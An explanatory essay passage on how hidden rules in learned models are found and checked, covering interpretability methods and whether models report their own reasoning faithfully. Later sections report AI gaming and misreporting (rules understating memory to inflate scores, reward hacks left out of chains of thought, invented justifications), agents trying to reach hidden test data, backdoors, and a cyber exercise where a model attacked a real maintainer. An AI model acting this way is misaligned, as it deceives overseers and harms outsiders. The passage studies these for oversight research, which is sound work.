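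Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and could also answer questions that Kepler's finding could not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's laws.

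Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers devised a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data, such as the preference for simple rules that Mingard and colleagues studied. In the probe, researchers give a trained network small new tasks and examine how it fills gaps in the data.

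The board game Othello provides the simplest version, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues trained another network to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. They then gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples, and asked it to label other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that works from the board should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. The probe measures these separately:

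- respecting the state = P(same label | same board)
- distinguishing the state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

Both are then rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gives every game the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

For the planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which in Newton's theory determine what happens next. The new tasks were to predict simple combinations of these quantities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones, so it was not extrapolating from the Newtonian state, even though it predicted the orbits almost perfectly.

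A second experiment asked the network for the force itself. Newton's law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on correct forces from thousands of simulated systems, including two values from each system on which they would test it. The masses within a system stay the same, so the network had to learn only how the force changes with distance. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples.

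Each sample produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the formula search was able to find it. The differences between the network's formulas are evidence that it had no single law of gravity to apply. The formulas themselves shouldn't be taken as laws stored in the network, because symbolic regression has to return some formula even when the predictions follow no neat law.

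The Othello results are more mixed. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. The same design without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so by this measure the training had not made it rely more on the board. But when the researchers trained both versions to identify whether black or white had more pieces, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so the Othello model must have learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues found signs that their networks grouped boards that allow the same next moves. That would be enough to predict legal moves, which is all the training had rewarded.

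They also gave a small version of the force test to three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten correct values and had to fill in the remaining values, without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best available.

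*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces the failure to the way the orbit network was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal representation of position was still rough, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

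They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then changed how far back the network could look. With a long history of positions, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

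r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are too few to draw an ellipse, so a network that sees little else has to work out the acceleration.

The original failure therefore doesn't mean that transformers can't learn such a law. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and their simulated planets all orbited a fixed sun of the same mass, so the network didn't have to learn how the force depends on mass. Researchers studying something whose law nobody knows would have less guidance about how much history to let the network use.

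### A score that leaves something out

In the examples so far, the score accurately measured how well a rule predicted. When a program searches for useful code, the score may also leave out something the code has to do, as happened in a study of computer caches. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again. When it is full, a rule determines which item to remove.

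In *VULCAN*, a paper for an April 2027 conference, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write fifty such rules in a loop like AlphaEvolve's. A simulator tested each rule on ten recordings of real storage traffic and compared it with the simple policy of removing whatever has been in the cache longest. Many rules keep notes about each item, such as how often it has been used, which also take up memory. Each rule's code had to report how many bytes of notes it kept per item, and the simulator used this figure to calculate when the cache was full.

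The paper's appendix reports that all fifty rules understated the size of their notes. Its main text mentions rules that declared 16 bytes and used up to 40. In an invented example, each item takes 100 bytes and its notes take 40, so a cache of 14,000 bytes has room for 100 items. If the code declares only 16 bytes of notes, the simulator allows 120 items, which would really need 16,800 bytes. The larger cache finds more of the requested data, which makes the rule look better than it is.

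According to the appendix, the fifty-step search produced rules that improved on the simple policy by 3% to 5.1%, and the false memory figures accounted for only part of this. According to the main text, "several" rules, not all fifty, had the fault, and the best rule's improvement after correction was between 1.2% and 13.66%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that some of the improvement was real. The model was not necessarily trying to cheat. Even if it got the number wrong by accident, the search would favour the mistake because it raised the score.

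Dwivedula and colleagues then let a more capable coding agent, Claude Code, inspect the simulator and write ten more rules. None used the memory loophole, but several overwrote values they were only supposed to read, and one contained a bug that released the same piece of memory twice. The tests missed this bug because they never called the faulty function, which deletes items by name, so the bug could not affect the rule's scores.

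Such faults don't appear in every search. Peng and colleagues audited 90 runs in which language models wrote rules for two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The models could not see the cases used for scoring. In three runs, agents tried to reconstruct those cases from the scores, and all three failed. One agent announced that it had found the right sequence of items, but only 1.1% of the sizes matched, about the same as the 1.2% expected from guessing among the 81 possible sizes.

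In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message also revealed where the scoring program was stored, but no program used this information. Two runs did use error messages to send the model extra results of its own calculations, though not the hidden cases.

The rules' performance on new cases is further evidence that the improvements were real. On a standard set of 20 bin-packing problems not used in the search, AgenticEvolve's rules used an average of 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, depending on the language model. A well-known human rule, which puts each item where it leaves the least space, used 5.8% more.

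The researchers were auditing their own system, and their separate work on equations was less reassuring. In an earlier run of that work, an error message revealed a file location, and later programs used it to load training data they were not supposed to have. The team restricted the error messages and repeated the runs of that version of the system. Agents in the final runs still tried to reach hidden data, but the audit found no successful attempt. The operating system did not block access, so this finding depends on having complete records of the code, outputs and reasoning.

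## How can people find out which rule a model uses?

The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of their methods produced rules that a doctor could read. The most direct way to know a model's rule is to train a readable model. If a model isn't readable, people can build a simpler one that imitates it, map which inputs influenced a decision, change an input and see how the decision changes, or trace the model's internal calculations. Any of these four methods can produce a convincing account of a rule that the model doesn't use.

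### Models that people can read

People can easily check a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions leading to a decision. But Caruana and colleagues point out that single trees are often much less accurate than more complex models. A larger tree may be more accurate, but nobody can easily read one with thousands of branches.

For the pneumonia data they chose an additive model. The program learns a separate curve for each fact about a patient, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores up. Their version also has terms for some pairs of facts:

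log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the predicted risk of death, β₀ is a starting score, fⱼ is the curve for fact xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is an adjustment for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. A total score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and a score of 0 means 50%. The model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 facts and ten for pairs, and a doctor can view each term as a graph.

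The asthma term was one that needed attention. Suppose everything else about a patient adds up to −2.2 and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure). The total is −2.7, a risk of 6.3%. If a doctor sets the term to zero, the risk becomes 10%. If the doctor redraws it so that asthma adds 0.5, the risk becomes 15.4%. The other 55 terms stay the same. Nobody can tell from the records which edit is right, so the new value has to come from medical knowledge.

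Using a readable model lost little accuracy here. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they were at most slightly better than the additive model.

The odd shape of the heart rate curve also led the researchers to find that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated any rate in that range as normal and entered 0, as they did for 91% of patients.

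However, a reader can see exactly what a curve does and still misunderstand why, because the curves describe associations in the records, not causes. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity or insurance. The second might reflect different treatment of very old patients, or it might be an accident of the model.

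Large models are also harder to check. The same researchers built an additive model that used 3,956 facts and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than examining the whole model. Those terms can explain the three predictions fairly well, but a bad term that affects only a few other patients could easily be missed.

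### Simpler imitations

If a complex model is already in use, an analyst can fit a surrogate model, a simple and readable model that imitates it. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the original. Calculating fidelity doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the analyst can use as many cases as the original model can process.

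Suppose a bank's network decides on 10,000 loan applications. An analyst fits a small decision tree that uses only income and debt, and the tree agrees with the network on 9,500 of them, so its fidelity is 95%. But the network also has a harmful rule that rejects people over 70 whose income and debts would otherwise qualify them. This rule affects 200 applicants, or 2% of the total. The tree does not use age, so it approves all of them. A manager who reads the tree and the 95% figure would conclude that age plays no part in the bank's decisions.

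A fidelity of 98% would not rule this out either, since the 200 people could make up all the remaining disagreements. The tree's fidelity is 0% among those 200, but the analyst would have to think of checking that group. A better check is to study the 500 cases on which the two models disagree. Qualified applicants over 70 make up 40% of them, which is hard to miss if the analyst compares ages.

A surrogate can also agree with a model while using a different rule. In the earlier loan example, the income rule and the branch rule give the same answer for 160 of the 200 customers. Someone could therefore present the income rule as a surrogate for the branch rule with 80% fidelity, although the branch rule ignores income. Once the branches close, fidelity falls to 50%.

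### Maps of what mattered

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on one decision. For a picture, software can display the scores as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that supposedly mattered most. Many of these methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate the idea with the function

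f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The gradient of a linear model with two inputs is its pair of weights, (w₁, w₂). If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 0.5, a change in the first input affects the output six times as much as an equal change in the second. A neural network's weights also hold what it learned in training, so a map that explains the network by showing each input's influence should change when the weights do.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps before and after. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test, in which they trained a network on examples with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one. Some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation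 and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the weights and the training data.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that a map that behaves like an edge detector may look coherent while having nothing to do with the decision. If the picture contains a bird, the map will outline the bird even if the network's weights are random, but a viewer may take the outline as proof that the network recognised the bird.

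Later work found that the failure was narrower than it first seemed. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified gave a different map when the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures, because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a clearly different map for a random network.

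Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them. Outside artificial pictures like these, researchers rarely have a known correct map for comparison. A map also shows which parts of an image influence the output, but not what the network does with them. In a chest X-ray, a bright spot on the technician's letters would clearly warn of a shortcut, but a bright area over the lungs could mean many things.

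### Changing an input

An analyst can also change one fact about a case and run the model again. In the loan example, the analyst could take a customer with a higher income who applied at a branch and change the place of application to online. A model using the branch rule would now refuse the customer, while a model using the income rule would still approve. This test can distinguish the two rules when the bank's held-out loans could not, because the analyst can invent a customer without needing to know whether that customer would repay. It shows which fact the model uses, but not whether that fact will keep predicting repayment.

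Changing one fact at a time can miss rules that combine facts. Suppose a model lends if either the customer's income or the place of application meets its condition. A customer who meets both conditions still gets the loan if only one fact changes, so neither fact appears to matter. The analyst has to change both to see their effect. For a model that uses 46 facts about each patient, there are 1,035 pairs to try, and if every fact were a yes-or-no answer, there would be about 70 trillion possible combinations.

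The changed case may also be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. It also requires that training prepared the model for that kind of change. If an analyst covers part of a photograph with a grey square and no training picture contained one, the output may change because of the square rather than what it hides.

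If an analyst tests a model by deleting asthma from a patient's medical record but leaving the wheezing, the edited record describes an unusual patient. The test will understate the model's response to asthma if that response depends partly on the wheezing.

### Tracing a network that adds

Changing a model's inputs, as the inductive bias probe did with the orbit network, reveals a rule only through the model's outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculation itself from a network's weights and internal activity. One of the field's most complete successes is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network they had trained to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, here one with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because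 120 is 7 more than 113.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It quickly memorised those, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could also answer nearly all the others correctly. It had evidently learned something more general, and the researchers worked out what it was.

The network places each number on a circle. For a number a, it calculates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the position moves round the circle. It does the same for b. Its middle layers then combine the results using two identities from school trigonometry:

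cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Adding the numbers has become adding two turns around the circle. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is true only when c is the right answer. For 100 + 20, the candidate 7 scores 1 because 100 + 20 − 7 = 113.

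With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 7. The network therefore adds up scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five count equally, which is a simplification, 7 scores 5.0, 15 scores 1.4 and 8 scores −2.0.

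A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. That alone resembles a high-fidelity surrogate, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others lowered its loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

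These experiments are much stronger evidence than a close match to the network's answers, because they show that the network depends on the proposed parts and needs little else. But the network was tiny, its task had an exact mathematical structure, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Different networks can also learn the same task by different methods. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, can learn modular addition without using these identities.

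An unsuitable mathematical tool can also hide a simple rule. Earlier researchers found a jumble of frequencies in networks that had learned modular multiplication, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to their use of a transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), you can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.

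### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and researchers have found less tidy rules inside them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each make some answers more likely than others. One neuron it lists makes results between 4 and 6 more likely.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer. Another works like a lookup table for final digits and promotes answers ending in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. Almost no part of the model represents the complete answer until the last few layers. The researchers intervened on the pathways and confirmed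 that they are separable.

Heuristics and trigonometry may partly be two descriptions of the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those patterns fit a clock-like method similar to the one in the small network. But Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that don't fit this method, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, and they acknowledge that their way of dividing up the calculation may not be the simplest.

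This finding makes it harder to check whether the model's arithmetic is reliable. Nanda and colleagues could write down one formula and see that it peaks at the right answer for every pair of numbers. When a model uses dozens of partial rules, a person has to know how they combine and for which numbers they might fail together.

### How far tracing reaches

The method behind the Haiku result uses a substitute model, in which Ameisen and colleagues replace some of the original model's neurons with a much larger set of artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something that people can name, such as Texas. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the next word.

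In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

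They also traced a medical case, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses. The model received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and had to choose what to ask next. The graph included preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the description didn't name it. When they intervened on the preeclampsia features, the model's leading question changed to one about decreased appetite, which would point to a disorder of the bile system.

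The researchers selected these successes. Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and capturing only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those cases.

When the features completely replaced the original neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. This is a severe test, because the researchers left out prompts on which the model was very confident, and errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss. These nodes guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right.

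A more useful figure is how much of the graph's influence passes through readable features instead of error nodes. In one example graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the important parts. The graph scored 61% on a stricter measure that counts only explanations complete from end to end. Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in exactly the right order.

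The part of a model that people cannot read can matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes related work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which about 100 features explained most of how the model matched verbs to their subjects. Removing the error nodes, which represent the unreadable part, severely disrupted the model, so the readable part could not work alone.

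Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. The original graphs took the model's attention as given, so they could not be used to explain why attention moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of a graph's parts, which Lindsey and colleagues had done by hand. By February 2026, Anthropic was using attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of the time. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists them among the tools staff used to investigate particular behaviours before release.

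*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, estimates that a circuit (the set of internal parts that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. The estimate applies only to behaviours that someone has chosen to study. The survey also warns that researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures, and that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

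They also note that parts outside the circuit may handle edge cases. This matters in a search for harmful rules, because a circuit could explain most of a model's behaviour and still miss a rule that affects 2% of cases, as the bank's tree did. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss computations important for safety. They write that finding nothing wrong with a model this way should reduce suspicion only modestly.

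## Can an AI system report its own rules truthfully?

Tracing a model's internal calculations takes a lot of work and often explains little. A reviewer could instead ask a language model how it decides. To check whether its answer is true, researchers need another way to learn the real rule. They have trained a known rule into a model, traced its calculations, or changed its input to see whether its behaviour changed.

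### Rules that researchers had trained in

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices such as whether to take a small certain sum or gamble on a larger one. One copy was trained to always choose the riskier option, though the examples never described the pattern. It described its own attitude in words such as "bold", while a copy trained on the safer options described itself as cautious. A model trained to write code with security holes reported that it wrote insecure code.

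Nobody had told the models about these habits, so the descriptions must have come from what training did to their weights. The descriptions were broad, however. Some models also had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report having one, but by default they could not name the trigger, which a reviewer would most need to know.

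In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) generated random weights for the factors in many kinds of decision, then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on choices that followed those weights. For example, a model might learn to choose between flats as if natural light mattered three times as much as quiet. The researchers measured how closely the model's choices followed the weights, then asked it how heavily it weighed each factor.

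The models could report the weights well. They could not have found them by repeating what people usually say about flats, because the weights were random, or by copying them from the training examples, which contained only choices. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including those about decisions whose weights the researchers had not set and had to estimate from the model's choices.

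A model might know no more about itself than an outsider could learn from its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by training one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and training a different model to predict the first model's answers, using the same record of those answers. The first model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, and its predictions changed when the researchers changed its behaviour. These results held on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

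### A correct sum and a false account of it

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a lookup of the final digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations by people, and imitating them helps it predict text. Describing its own calculation had no comparable benefit in training. The reply was not necessarily a lie, because the model may have had no access to the method it used.

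The reply explains well why 95 is right, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict when the model will fail. A tester who believed it would concentrate on sums with many carries, but the real method could go wrong wherever the estimate is too rough to choose between two totals with the same final digit.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reviewer can read it without questioning the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the suggested option when the hint was there, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers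 then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

If a model mentions only 25% of the hints it uses, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a hint had no effect. Suppose a hint determined 100 of a model's answers and had no effect on another 100. The model mentions the hint in 25 of the first group and, for simplicity, in none of the second, so any mention shows that the hint determined the answer. Of the 175 answers that don't mention the hint, it determined 75, or 43%. A reviewer who began with a 50% suspicion that the hint determined an answer should therefore still have a 43% suspicion after reading reasoning that doesn't mention it.

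Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks that contained a reward hack, a way to get a high score without doing the intended task. The models learned to use the hacks in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so no single "honesty rate" would have predicted both figures.

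Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. If it says yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, though not entirely.

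Lindsey and colleagues traced such a case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it that a person had worked this out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the person's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it, although its written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation.

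### Training that penalises the admission

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of training any production model.

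Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though hacking increased. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

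Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's chains of thought to scoring. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the model's openness changed.

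Penalising only a model's final output may still lead it to leave things out of its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small artificial tasks in which researchers penalised models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which nobody had penalised.

Training can also reward a model for admitting faults. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 state separately whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this statement only for honesty, so admitting a fault could not lower the score for the main answer. The model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and training made these admissions modestly more honest. The method cannot make a model report something it has no access to, which may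 include how it does arithmetic.

### What a model says and what it does

A reviewer who wants to know what a model would do in a certain situation could ask it to judge that situation. An incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reason to compare such judgements with how models behave. The institute had set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

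In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the model submitted the code, using a simulator in place of the internet. On a long task, a model periodically continues from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements at a time to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer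 and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often recognised that it was being tested. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models.

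Unlike the false account of addition, Mythos 5's answers about harm were correct, but the model did not act in line with them during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this.

The written reasoning often contained no warning either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion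 that would let the attack continue. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable models did, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

*why do models task game* describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose reasoning contained rough calculations and excuses that supported the conclusion that it had succeeded. Models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive, so a monitor that looks for stated bad intentions will miss them and may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions.

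### Using an answer as evidence

Even so, reading what models write has proved useful. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* notes that chains of thought have helped people detect reward hacking during training, though their usefulness may be fragile. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 other simulated hacking exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an email account. That suggests it would have attacked more often if attacking had been easier, which the 60% figure alone could not show.

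A model's answers to questions can also include something missing from its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in 2% of these exercises. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the 45% doesn't establish what influenced the model while it was working.

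An admission of a fault deserves more weight than a denial, but both need checking. If a bank's model reports that it marks down applicants over 70, the bank can change the ages on some applications and see whether the decisions change. The report could save the bank from searching through many combinations of facts to find the rule. If the model denies using age, the bank should run the same test, because a false denial that nobody checks leaves the rule in use. Testing a false admission wastes some of the bank's time.

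The bank could also measure how reliable such answers are by training known rules into copies of the model, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and counting how often the copies report them. The result would apply to rules and questions of that kind. It might not apply to a rule that the model has learned not to mention, because the copies would not have been trained to omit theirs.

Anthropic says that when it investigates model misconduct, its researchers similarly read the model's written reasoning with caution, and also look at how its behaviour changes in similar runs or when they alter the setting. When what a model writes conflicts with what it does, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend giving weight to what it does. They also recommend counting a harmful action in a test as important evidence, even if the model wrote that nobody involved was real.

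## Must a rule be understood, or is a good record enough?

Researchers can trace only part of a large model's calculations, and the model's own account of them may be false. Some philosophers think people may still use a rule they don't understand if its record is good enough, because people already rely on many things they can't explain. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues instead that decisions that seriously affect people's lives should be made with rules that people can read.

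### The case for relying on a record

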